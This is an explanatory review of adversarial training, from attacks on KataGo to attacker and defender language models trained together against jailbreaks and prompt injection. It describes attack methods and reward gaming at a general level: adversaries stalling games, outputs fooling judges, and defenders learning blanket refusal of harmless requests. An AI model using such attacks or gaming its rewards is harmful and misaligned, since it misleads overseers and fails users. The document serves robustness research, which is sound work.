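Retraining the runner against the adversary alone cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner lost its skill against the ordinary blocker. Retraining it against both opponents protected it about as well against the adversary, but the ordinary blocker's win rate rose from 48% before retraining to 57%.

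Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on each retrained runner. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one, and they also beat the original runner. But they used a different tactic, tripping the runner by lying in its path. Gleave and colleagues find this somewhat promising because the retrained runner no longer fell over just from seeing its opponent. They tested only one round of retraining, in one game.

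### Training an adversary for KataGo

These robots were not especially skilled, so a much stronger agent might not have had their weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 × 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

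KataGo's neural network assigns a probability to each possible next move from a given position and estimates the chance of winning. When KataGo plays directly from the move probabilities, it is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Normally it also uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time and explores promising lines further. The amount of search is set in visits per move, where each visit is one pass down the tree. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

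The adversary also searches, but an ordinary self-play search would predict KataGo's replies poorly. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict its opponent's moves because the opponent is a copy of itself, whereas the adversary plays very differently from KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the adversary grey-box access to KataGo's network. At each of KataGo's turns in the search tree, the search runs that network and samples a move from its move probabilities.

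This shortcut models KataGo as if it did not search. Wang and colleagues also built an exact version that reruns KataGo's full search for every imagined reply. Its computation grows in proportion to the victim's search budget, so an adversary facing a 4,096-visit victim would need about 4,096 times as much. The shortcut was good enough for their best adversary, which used 600 visits per move. More visits did not help and may have hurt, which suggests that the adversary's strategy doesn't depend on looking far ahead.

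The adversary starts with random parameters and learns only from its own moves, since the aim is to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it. A random beginner would lose every game to the finished KataGo, so Wang and colleagues used a curriculum:

1. The adversary first plays an early version of KataGo that does not search.
2. When its win rate passes a threshold, it moves on to a later version.
3. Once it can beat the latest version, the program gradually increases that version's search budget.

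The adversary can also learn something from games it loses, because KataGo's training method makes the network predict details such as which player will own each point on the board.

### Two exploits

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics chip, which is 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to end the game too early.

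The adversary secured one corner and scattered hopeless stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed and the adversary passed too, which ends a game of Go. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with, the stray stones prevented that area from counting as KataGo's territory, so the adversary won with its corner. Human players usually agree to remove hopeless stones before counting, which would have given KataGo an easy win.

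Wang and colleagues blocked this exploit with a simple rule that prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The rule barely affected ordinary play. KataGo with the rule won 461 of 1,000 games against KataGo without it when both used 2,048 visits.

Running the attack again on the defended KataGo produced a second exploit that does not depend on scoring rules. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could prevent this by capturing the small group first, but it usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until very late, often until one move before it loses the ring.

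Wang and colleagues' cyclic adversary won all 1,048 games against the defended KataGo network when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when it used 4,096 visits. Against the undefended network, the adversary won 97.3% at 4,096 visits, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be between about 58% and 84%. At that budget, a single move takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer. More search reduced the adversary's win rate, but not by enough to be a practical defence.

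Both adversaries beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs, who themselves lose to KataGo. Each adversary, trained with a fraction of KataGo's compute, had found a particular weakness in KataGo and had not become a better Go player overall.

Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary is a weak player and its search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's. People can use the method more flexibly. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer.

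Pelrine won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By comparison, Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes an official match in which Shin, the world's strongest professional, received a two-stone head start and extra time because people can no longer compete with top programs on even terms.

### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, after Wang and colleagues published an early version of their work, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions based on the cyclic attack. As players found other kinds of cyclic position, he added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo won all 50 test games against the original adversary using just 32 visits.

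Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had more than twice as much training on these positions. They report that more training against a defended network raised the original adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%, with 8% of the compute used for the defence. They give no search budget for the 92%. At high budgets, their cyclic adversaries won less often. Against the December network, they won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536 visits, and against the May network they won 75% and 56%.

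They also found an exploit that does not involve rings. An adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack trained against the December network and ended up winning 91% of games at 512 visits. In these games, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then needs to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid that capture because it would recreate an earlier position. As a result, a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

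During training, this adversary learned to drag games out to the move limit, where the program scored the unfinished board. Tseng and colleagues worried that it would exploit its reward by stalling in positions that counted as wins only because play had stopped. They began counting games that reached the limit as losses, which cut the share of such games from 59% to 22%. The stalling stopped when they made the penalty larger than that for an ordinary loss.

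KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks to the training in February 2024, and by May neither worked well. The win rate of the adversary that exploited the gift of two stones fell from 91% to 0%, measured over 200 games, and the cyclic adversary's fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. After this repair, Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary that won 75% of its games against the May network. They built on the 2023 adversary and needed 293 more GPU-days, about 0.7% of the compute used to train the victim.

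### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer used few adversarial positions to avoid weakening its ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues gave robustness more weight. They started with the undefended KataGo and the original cyclic adversary and trained them in turn for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. When KataGo's win rate stopped improving, they froze it and trained the adversary.

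This process avoided the cycling that often affects competing learners. At 16 visits or more, each new victim typically beat the adversary it had just trained against and all earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to a stock of training games large enough to keep those from every earlier round. At 256 visits, victims soon won more than 95% of games against the latest adversary, but they rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary was a weak player.

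But the last adversary still won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It used 26% as much compute as the victim, whose total includes the compute used for all the earlier adversaries.

Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate victims. They started from an early checkpoint that could beat undefended KataGo only when KataGo used a single visit. After training with less than 5% of the victim's compute, the new adversary won 81% of games against the final victim at 512 visits. It also rediscovered a form of the cyclic attack. Victims that had beaten eight earlier adversaries lost to a ninth and to this new one, both of which used the same basic idea.

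The fresh adversary did much worse when the victim searched more, winning only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and further training did not help. A second new adversary, which started from the original cyclic one, won 91% of games at 512 visits but also failed at high visit counts. The original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at higher visit counts, so the victim's nine rounds of training had made attacks considerably harder.

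The defence also weakened ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original undefended network beat the final victim in 66% of games. This trade-off came from the training and isn't inherent to Go, since a perfect player would be both strong and robust.

The nine rounds also show how easily a weak attack can make a defence look good. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did relatively badly against the victims they trained on, which would have made those victims seem more robust than the others. But the last adversary beat all of them, even at high search budgets, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

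The table gives Tseng and colleagues' main results, along with the earlier ones from Wang and colleagues. The last column is the total compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, divided by the compute used to train the victim.

| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
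| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Last of the nine | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh | 512 | 81% | 5% |
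| After nine rounds | Fresh | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wang and colleagues had put the original adversary's compute at 14% of KataGo's. The 10% here is a later estimate.

### Changing the network

KataGo and similar programs used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which then fails when the group forms a large ring. A vision transformer might avoid this problem because it can relate distant parts of the board in a single step.

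Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. Without retraining, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After retraining, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, so convolution is not the only cause of the weakness.

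This result is less informative about how much compute the attack needs. The vision transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 40,000 for the May 2024 KataGo, so the adversary's total compute was over four times its victim's. The retraining alone took about 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the victim's compute. Tseng and colleagues also don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would be safe.

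A network design that alternates convolutional and transformer layers has since resisted the cyclic attack better than a purely convolutional one. Ju, Wu and colleagues describe the design, ResTNet, in a 2025 conference paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They trained one ResTNet and one purely convolutional network on the same million games between strong human players. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the cyclic adversary's probability of a successful attack was 70% against the convolutional network and 24% against ResTNet. ResTNet was also the stronger player, winning 61% of its games against a set of KataGo models, compared with 54% for the convolutional network.

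The architecture probably accounts for the difference, since the two networks learned from the same games. But the 24 games come from an adversary trained to beat KataGo, and the hand-made positions had also worked very well against that adversary until it was retrained.

### Three measures of robustness

A Go program has no obvious threshold at which it counts as robust, so Tseng and colleagues propose three measures. The same victim can count as robust by one measure but not by another.

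**Human robustness** concerns mistakes that a person would not make. Imagine an observer who knows everything about the game and can hand any of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program is human-robust if the observer can't find any point where that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. The observer chooses the point because the person would otherwise have to predict the program's mistakes.

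All the defended programs fail this test. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur can defend against these attacks almost every time, by capturing the group inside the ring or by not giving away the two stones.

**Training-compute robustness** is the cost of producing a successful adversary. For a policy π and a level p, it is

C(π, p) = the least compute that can train an adversary to beat π in at least a share 1 − p of games

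The adversary may use no more computation per move than π does. At p = 0.5, an attacker needs at most as much training as π received, because the attacker could repeat that training and win half the games. Dividing the amount of training the attacker needs by the amount π received gives a relative measure between 0 and 1. With white-box access, the measure is zero at p = 0.5, since the attacker can copy π without any training.

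Experiments can only put an upper bound on the compute needed to beat a victim, because nobody can try every way of training an adversary. The bound also depends on luck. One of Tseng and colleagues' cyclic adversaries needed 1,098 GPU-days of extra training, while another needed only 293 and did better against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. By this measure, the nine-round victim is weak at 512 visits, because an adversary trained with 5% of the victim's compute beat it 81% of the time. The vision transformer result is uninformative if we count all of the adversary's compute, which was 467% of the victim's, well above the ceiling of 100%.

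The fresh adversary's computation was small in percentage terms, but its 1,401 GPU-days would still take a single V100 almost four years. A research group or a company could pay for such an attack, but few individuals could.

**Inference-compute robustness** is how quickly the victim's win rate rises with more search. A robust program should be able to correct its mistakes if it has time to check its moves. Against the fresh adversary, the nine-round victim's win rate rose from 19% at 512 visits to 96% at 4,096. Against the last adversary of the nine rounds, it rose only from 41% at 4,096 visits to 58% at 65,536.

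For comparison, Tseng and colleagues measured how fast each victim improves with more search against a copy of itself whose search budget is fixed. The defended victims needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat their own copies, so none of them is strongly robust by this measure. They were fairly robust against the fresh adversary and the one that exploited the two-stone gift.

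The right measure depends on how people use the program. An operator who can run more search may not care much about an attack that works only at 512 visits. Someone who wants to know whether the program has learned the basic principles of Go will care a great deal, because an amateur would not lose to it.

### Too few attacks, or too little learned from each?

Tseng and colleagues give two possible reasons why the defences failed. The victims may have faced too few kinds of attack, or they may have generalised too little from the attacks they faced.

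The similarity of the successful attacks suggests that the victims generalize poorly. The adversaries in all nine rounds captured a ring, varying only details such as its size, its position and the shape of the group inside. A person would find these differences subtle and all the versions about equally easy to stop. The victims played many games against each version and still lost to the next. They seem to have learned to recognise particular shapes without learning the general rule that a ring with few empty points next to it is in danger.

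Wang and colleagues looked inside KataGo for the source of the error. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, so that one contained a closed ring and the other did not. The network processed them similarly through its 25th layer, but in the 26th a few components responded very differently. Training on cyclic positions changed those components in much the same way as breaking the ring did. This suggests that the repair acted on a small part of the network, though it doesn't show how far the repair generalizes.

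On the other hand, the victims' training was not very diverse. Each adversary in the nine rounds started from the previous one, so they were all similar. A learner that plays only against itself also has little reason to explore positions that neither side would normally aim for. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo learned a way of judging whether groups are safe that works in ordinary games but fails on rings. The two-stone gift is better evidence of narrow training than of poor generalization, since KataGo would not have learned to avoid it from any number of rings.

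Self-play can't be the whole explanation, however, because Ju and colleagues' convolutional network had learned from human games and was still vulnerable 70% of the time. Rings of this kind are presumably rare in human games too, so a shortage of examples could explain both cases, but replacing self-play with human games would not be enough.

Of the two explanations, the experiments give more direct support to poor generalization, because attacks based on the same idea kept succeeding after victims had trained against it. More varied training might still work, since nobody has tried it on a large scale. Victims needed little compute to learn to beat any fixed adversary, whereas finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks may protect a Go program, if someone can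 find a way to produce them with less compute. They also suggest training against a population of opponents, and defences that keep updating the victim while the attacker learns.

One could test this by training victims on 10, 100 and 1,000 independently found attacks and measuring how hard it is to find a new attack each time. If new attacks kept getting harder to find, a lack of variety would be the main problem, but if the difficulty levelled off, the victims would need a better way of learning from each example.

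### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The networks that Tseng and colleagues attacked are no longer KataGo's best. By May 2024, the project had begun releasing larger and stronger networks, which would have needed extra engineering work to attack. KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that the service has switched to KataGo's strongest transformer network and that its analysis is now much stronger at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. AI Sensei sells this analysis, and its claim is about ordinary games, not games against an opponent looking for weaknesses.

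Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with KataGo's creator, lists circular groups among what Go programs still struggle with. Transformers might help, as they did in Ju and colleagues' mixed network, but Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer shows that they don't guarantee robustness. No one appears to have published an attempt to train a new adversary against KataGo's transformer networks, so how hard they are to beat is unknown.

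## Training attacker and defender language models together

Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and its adversary in turn, and developers have begun to train language models in much the same way. One model, the attacker, writes prompts that another, the defender, has to handle. Some prompts are jailbreaks, meant to get harmful help that the defender would normally refuse. Others are prompt injections, meant to make the defender obey someone who has no authority over it. For example, a stranger could hide instructions in a web page for someone's AI assistant to read.

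The usual alternative is to train a defender on a fixed collection of attacks written by people or other models. In the OpenAI paper *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue that these collections are so small that a model soon overfits to their patterns and remains vulnerable to adaptive attackers.

### One round of training

A round of jailbreak training starts from a seed, a plain request that may be harmful or harmless. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use rounds like this:

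1. The attacker rewrites the seed. It disguises a harmful request, or makes a harmless one look suspicious without changing what it asks for.
2. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and responds.
3. A judge, which is another language model, labels the exchange. It decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the response was a refusal.
4. The program converts the labels into a reward for each side and updates both, so that text which earned more becomes more likely.

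Both sides can reason before they write, but neither sees the other's reasoning.

For prompt injection, the defender is usually partway through a task, such as searching the web or sorting email. The program pauses it, lets the attacker insert text into one tool result, and then lets the defender continue. In some of these tasks, a few lines of code can replace the judge. For instance, if the defender's instructions forbid revealing a PIN, the program only has to check whether the response contains the PIN.

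### Why a defender learns to refuse everything

Suppose the defender gets a reward of 1 for a harmless response and −1 for a harmful one. A refusal is always harmless, so a defender that refuses every request gets the highest possible reward even though it is useless.

Liu and colleagues found a similar result when they tested a competing defence, LLM-LAT, on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The defence removed nearly all harmful responses, but it also cut the share of requests the model answered on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, from 92.4% to 0.4%.

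They avoid this in their own method by adding a second reward, which is positive if the defender refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one, and negative if it does the opposite. With both rewards set to 1, a defender that refuses everything gets 2 on each harmful prompt and 0 on each harmless one, where the two rewards cancel. If half the prompts are harmless, it averages 1, while a defender that refuses only the harmful ones averages 2.

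The attacker receives the negative of both rewards, so it also gains when the defender refuses a harmless prompt. This encourages it to write harmless requests that look dangerous, which the defender needs to train on. But if the attacker turned every seed into a harmful prompt, refusing everything would again be the defender's best policy. Liu and colleagues therefore give the attacker an extra reward when a harmful seed stays harmful or a harmless one stays harmless after rewriting, and they send half of the seeds to the defender unaltered.

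Wallace and colleagues reward the defender both for resisting the attack and for finishing the user's original task, so a defender that stops work whenever it reads something odd gets no reward for the task.

### One model in both roles

In Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both the attacker and the defender, with different instructions for each. The two roles pull the same parameters in opposite directions, so the method normalises rewards separately for each role, a step Liu and colleagues found critical. Training takes 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks, mainly because the model also has to write the attacks.

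They also prove a safety guarantee for an idealised zero-sum version of the game. Let r be the defender's reward. It is −1 for an unsafe response, at least 0 for a safe one and exactly 0 for a refusal, whatever the prompt. At a Nash equilibrium, they show, the defender responds safely to every prompt:

r(prompt, response) ≥ 0

The proof is by contradiction. If the defender gave an unsafe response to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time and keep the defender's reward at −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, which earns 0, so the two policies were not in equilibrium.

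This depends on several assumptions:

- Training has to reach an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues do not claim it will.
- "Safe" means safe according to the judge. If the judge overlooks a kind of harm, so does the guarantee.
- The proof treats the defender as giving one fixed response to each prompt, whereas a language model's responses vary. As Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, point out, the guarantee then covers only the average. A defender that earned 0.5 for 90% of its responses to some prompt and gave an unsafe response the other 10% of the time would average 0.35, which satisfies the inequality.
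- The rewards in actual training include extra terms, such as the one for keeping a harmless seed harmless. Liu and colleagues treat these as limits on which policies are allowed, and argue that the proof still applies. But one of their limits is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, which rules out the always-refusing policy that the proof relies on. The argument then needs another policy that is allowed and safe on every prompt.

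Wen and colleagues use a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the defender gives its best possible response to every prompt, including prompts the attacker would never send. They prove that every response is then safe, provided that a safe refusal is always available. This conclusion is stronger, but it follows almost directly from the stronger assumption about the defender.

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that a defender can be in equilibrium and still be useless. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts for which no response earns more than a refusal. A defender that refuses everything can't do better, and the attacker can't push its reward below 0, so the two are in equilibrium. An ideal defender that helps with every harmless request is also in equilibrium against this kind of attacker and also earns 0, so the reward doesn't distinguish the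 two defenders.

This is a good objection to the idea that the theorem guarantees a useful model. It is weaker against Self-RedTeam in practice, because La Malfa and colleagues leave the seed prompts out of their analysis, and harmless seeds are the main protection against blanket refusal.

They also criticise the shared parameters. With separate models, an update that improves the defender's responses leaves the attacker's prompts as they were. With one model, the same update also changes how the attacker writes. Let g_D be the gradient that improves the defender's responses and g_A the gradient that improves the attacker's prompts. A small update of size η along g_D then changes the attacker's prompts, and this change alone alters the attacker's expected reward by about

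η g_A · g_D

The dot denotes the inner product of the two gradients, which is positive when they point in similar directions. The attacker therefore can't adapt independently of the defender. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the two roles settle into agreement and that the attacks put less pressure on the defence.

To address this, they freeze the shared model and train a small add-on for each role. They report that their attackers have a success rate about 10% higher than Self-RedTeam's when the two methods' attackers and defenders play each other, and about 15% higher against the original model. This supports their explanation, but their method also changes far fewer parameters than Self-RedTeam, so separating the roles may not account for the whole difference.

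### Separate attackers and defenders

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) give a more basic reason for using two models. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when given the right prompt is therefore an unsafe defender.

AdvGame, the method of Paulus and colleagues, also drops the zero-sum reward. In a zero-sum game, an attacker could win by getting the defender to write gibberish, which is neither a good answer nor a good refusal. Paulus and colleagues expect attackers to take this easy route, which would teach the defender little about safety. AdvGame rewards the attacker on a harmful seed only if the defender complies, and on a harmless seed only if the defender refuses, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

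The judge in AdvGame compares texts in pairs, because language models are better at choosing between two responses than at giving each a consistent score. The attacker writes two versions of each seed, and the defender writes two responses to each version. For a harmless seed, the judge prefers the more helpful response. For a harmful one, it prefers the response that better steers the user towards safe information on a related subject. Training then minimises

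loss = −log σ(β[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

w is the response that won the comparison and l is the one that lost. π is the probability that the current model gives a response, π₀ is that probability before training, β is 0.1, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss starts at 0.69. If the model doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, the loss falls to 0.63. Similar formulas apply to the attacker.

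Wen and colleagues' method, MAGIC, also uses two models but keeps the zero-sum safety reward. An ordinary model often refuses to write attacks, so they first train the attacker on examples that cover 20 ways of rewriting a request and include the reasoning behind each rewrite. The attacker and defender then train in turns, with one frozen while the other learns.

The learning rule in MAGIC is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares them:

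advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four responses earn rewards of 2, 2, 2 and −2, each good response has an advantage of 0.58 and the bad one has an advantage of −1.73, so training makes the bad one much less likely. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Coevolution stalls in the same way during disengagement, when one side beats the other so consistently that the outcomes no longer vary.

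Wen and colleagues describe MAGIC as a multi-turn method, but in the training algorithm they give, each round has one attack and one response. Only their tests include longer conversations.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) train the models on real multi-turn conversations. The attacker sees each response before it writes its next message and gets a separate reward for every turn, so it can learn which message made the attack succeed. It first trains alone, on single prompts and then on conversations, so that the defender doesn't dominate when the two start to train alternately.

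The judge scores the attacker on how harmful the response is, on the quality of its prompt and, if it is a reasoning model, on the quality of its reasoning. It scores the defender on safety for harmful requests and on helpfulness for harmless ones. The program normalises each score within its group before adding the scores to get the reward. Suppose two attacks score 0.1 and 0.9 for harm, and 0.6 and 0.5 for prompt quality. The raw totals are 0.7 and 1.4, so prompt quality hardly matters. After normalisation, each score contributes +1 to one attack and −1 to the other, so with equal weights the two attacks tie. Bullwinkel and colleagues also had to add fixed rules against outputs that fool the judge.

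Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable for this kind of training and got much worse defenders from it. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that GRPO works with their changes, and that their defenders are about as safe as those from other recent methods and keep their general abilities.

### How the defenders compare

Three of the studies trained Alibaba's small model Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on several of the same benchmarks. The attack columns give the share of test prompts that drew a harmful response, according to each study's judge. WildJailbreak contains disguised requests, both harmful and harmless, HarmBench's attacks come from earlier jailbreaking methods, and DAN is a set of jailbreaks that people shared online. The next two columns give the share of harmless requests that the model answered. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a stronger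 model. All figures are percentages.

| Tested by | Model | WildJailbreak attacks | HarmBench attacks | DAN attacks | WildJailbreak harmless, answered | XSTest harmless, answered | AlpacaEval 2 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Original | 86.4 | 27.8 | 39.0 | 99.2 | 94.8 | 33.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | Self-RedTeam | 48.9 | 16.1 | 22.2 | 97.9 | 96.0 | 34.9 |
| Paulus and colleagues | Original | 69.6 | 31.6 | 36.3 | 100.0 | 82.4 | 29.9 |
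| Paulus and colleagues | Self-RedTeam | 41.1 | 16.8 | 36.3 | 98.4 | 82.8 | 28.6 |
| Paulus and colleagues | AdvGame | 8.5 | 4.7 | 10.3 | 94.4 | 81.2 | 27.6 |
| Wen and colleagues | Original | 70.1 | 36.3 | 32.7 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
| Wen and colleagues | Self-RedTeam | 44.2 | 23.7 | 32.3 | 98.0 | 90.4 | 34.3 |
| Wen and colleagues | MAGIC | 19.8 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

All three methods made the model much harder to attack but slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. The three studies reported different scores for the same original model, so their scores are not comparable. But both teams that retested Self-RedTeam's published model confirmed its gains on WildJailbreak and HarmBench. They found almost no gain on DAN, where Liu and colleagues had reported a large one. Both teams were promoting rival methods, but if they had been trying to make Self-RedTeam look bad,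 they would have had little reason to confirm its other gains. The DAN results may depend on the criteria for a successful attack.

Training mostly preserved the models' general ability. AdvGame's Qwen model scored 71.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, both before and after. But MAGIC lowered the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 34.2% to 30.8%. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, it also lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 38.1% to 31.0%.

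The side effects were worse on Llama 3.1 8B. AdvGame reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. On XSTest, the share of harmless requests answered rose slightly, from 84.4% to 88.0%. The defender refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak but not more plain ones, which a single test of over-refusal could easily have missed.

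### Does the attacker need to learn?

Each of these teams also trained a defender without a learning attacker. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on fixed attack data, which cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 74.2% to 50.5%. Self-play cut it to 37.2%, so fixed data gave almost two thirds of the improvement that self-play did. On DAN, the two methods had nearly equal rates, at 10.4% and 10.6%.

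Paulus and colleagues also trained a defender against an attacker that learned only to format its output, not to succeed. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against this defender 16.6% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the full method and 69.6% for the original model. Other design choices mattered more. Scoring responses one at a time instead of in pairs raised the rate to 30.8%, and generating the training text with the latest models instead of a moving average of recent versions raised it to 49.5%.

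In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the defender trained against a frozen attacker was harder to attack than MAGIC's. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it 12.7% of the time, compared with 19.8% for MAGIC. But it answered only 81.2% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 94.5%, and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 23.5%, compared with 33.2%. A defender trained on plain harmful requests, with no attacker, also had a 12.7% attack success rate, but it answered only 49.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests.

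So most of the fall in attack success comes from training on attacks of some kind. A learning attacker reduces attack success further in two of the three studies. In the third, it instead produces a defender that refuses fewer harmless requests and follows instructions better.

### Attacks that adapt to the defender

The attacks in the table were written before the tests, often against other models. All three teams also ran methods that adapt to the defender under attack. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite a prompt repeatedly based on the defender's responses, and TAP searches a tree of such rewrites. GCG needs white-box access because it uses the defender's gradients to find a string of characters, usually unreadable, that makes the defender comply.

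On HarmBench, AdvGame training reduced PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B from 45.0% to 7.2%, and TAP's from 48.8% to 10.0%. The protection was weaker against GCG, which still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%. Paulus and colleagues had trained the model only against readable attacks, and GCG's are usually unreadable.

The other defenders held up less well. MAGIC reduced the success rate of PAIR from 44.4% to 25.3%, and that of AutoDAN-Turbo, another automated attack, from 75.0% to 54.7%. Both reduced rates are far above the 5.5% for ready-made HarmBench attacks. Some of the gap is probably due to the judge. Wen and colleagues used GPT-4o here, which seems to have been stricter than the judge in their main tests. It counted 13.4% of responses to undisguised HarmBench requests as harmful, while the main judge counted 1.9%.

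Attacks over long conversations were the hardest to defend against. In X-Teaming, language models plan an attack over several turns. Wen and colleagues made ten attempts at each harmful request. The share of requests for which at least one attempt worked fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%, and the share of individual attempts that worked fell from 50.7% to 43.0%. If attempts at the same request were independent, a 43% success rate per attempt would give 99.6% over ten. The actual figure is lower, so the defender must resist some requests consistently but not others. Self-RedTeam also did poorly on this test. In Liu and colleagues' version, the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 88% to 80%.

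### Why attackers repeat themselves

An attacker can do best against a fixed defender without varying its attacks. If one way of disguising a request works 60% of the time and another works 50%, the attacker gets the most reward by always using the first. Training leads it to use that disguise until it hardly tries anything else, and the defender then learns to resist only that one.

Liu and colleagues measured the variety of attacks by having GPT-4o sort them into 35 known tactics. When they trained an attacker against a frozen defender, a single tactic made up 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic made up more than 30%. They calculated that the self-play attacker effectively used 4.6 tactics, still a small share of the 35, compared with 1.9 for the other attacker. A defender that learns makes each tactic less effective once it becomes common, which gives the attacker a reason to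 switch.

Training against a defender that also learns doesn't always keep an attacker's attacks varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attackers still lost variety during co-training, and two recent techniques meant to prevent this in GRPO didn't solve the problem. Wallace and colleagues likewise report that self-play with a single defender often left the attacker with a narrow class of attacks.

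Wallace and colleagues got more variety by using several defenders, as Vinitsky and colleagues had done with several adversaries for a robot. For example, two defenders might have different weaknesses, so that one attack works 90% of the time on the first and 10% on the second, and another attack does the reverse. An attacker that always uses the same attack averages 50%. A universal attack that works 60% of the time on either defender would be better, but an attacker that first finds out which defender it faces can reach 90%.

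In one experiment, an attacker trained against nine frozen defenders, and the attacks it found for each defender were then tried on the other eight. The attacks often failed on those other defenders, so the attacker had learned to tailor them to each one.

### How GPT-Red trains

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained an attacker called GPT-Red on a much larger scale. They started from GPT-5.5, then the company's best model, and trained the attacker against GPT-5.5 and a range of earlier models. The training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. They describe it as the largest published safety training run.

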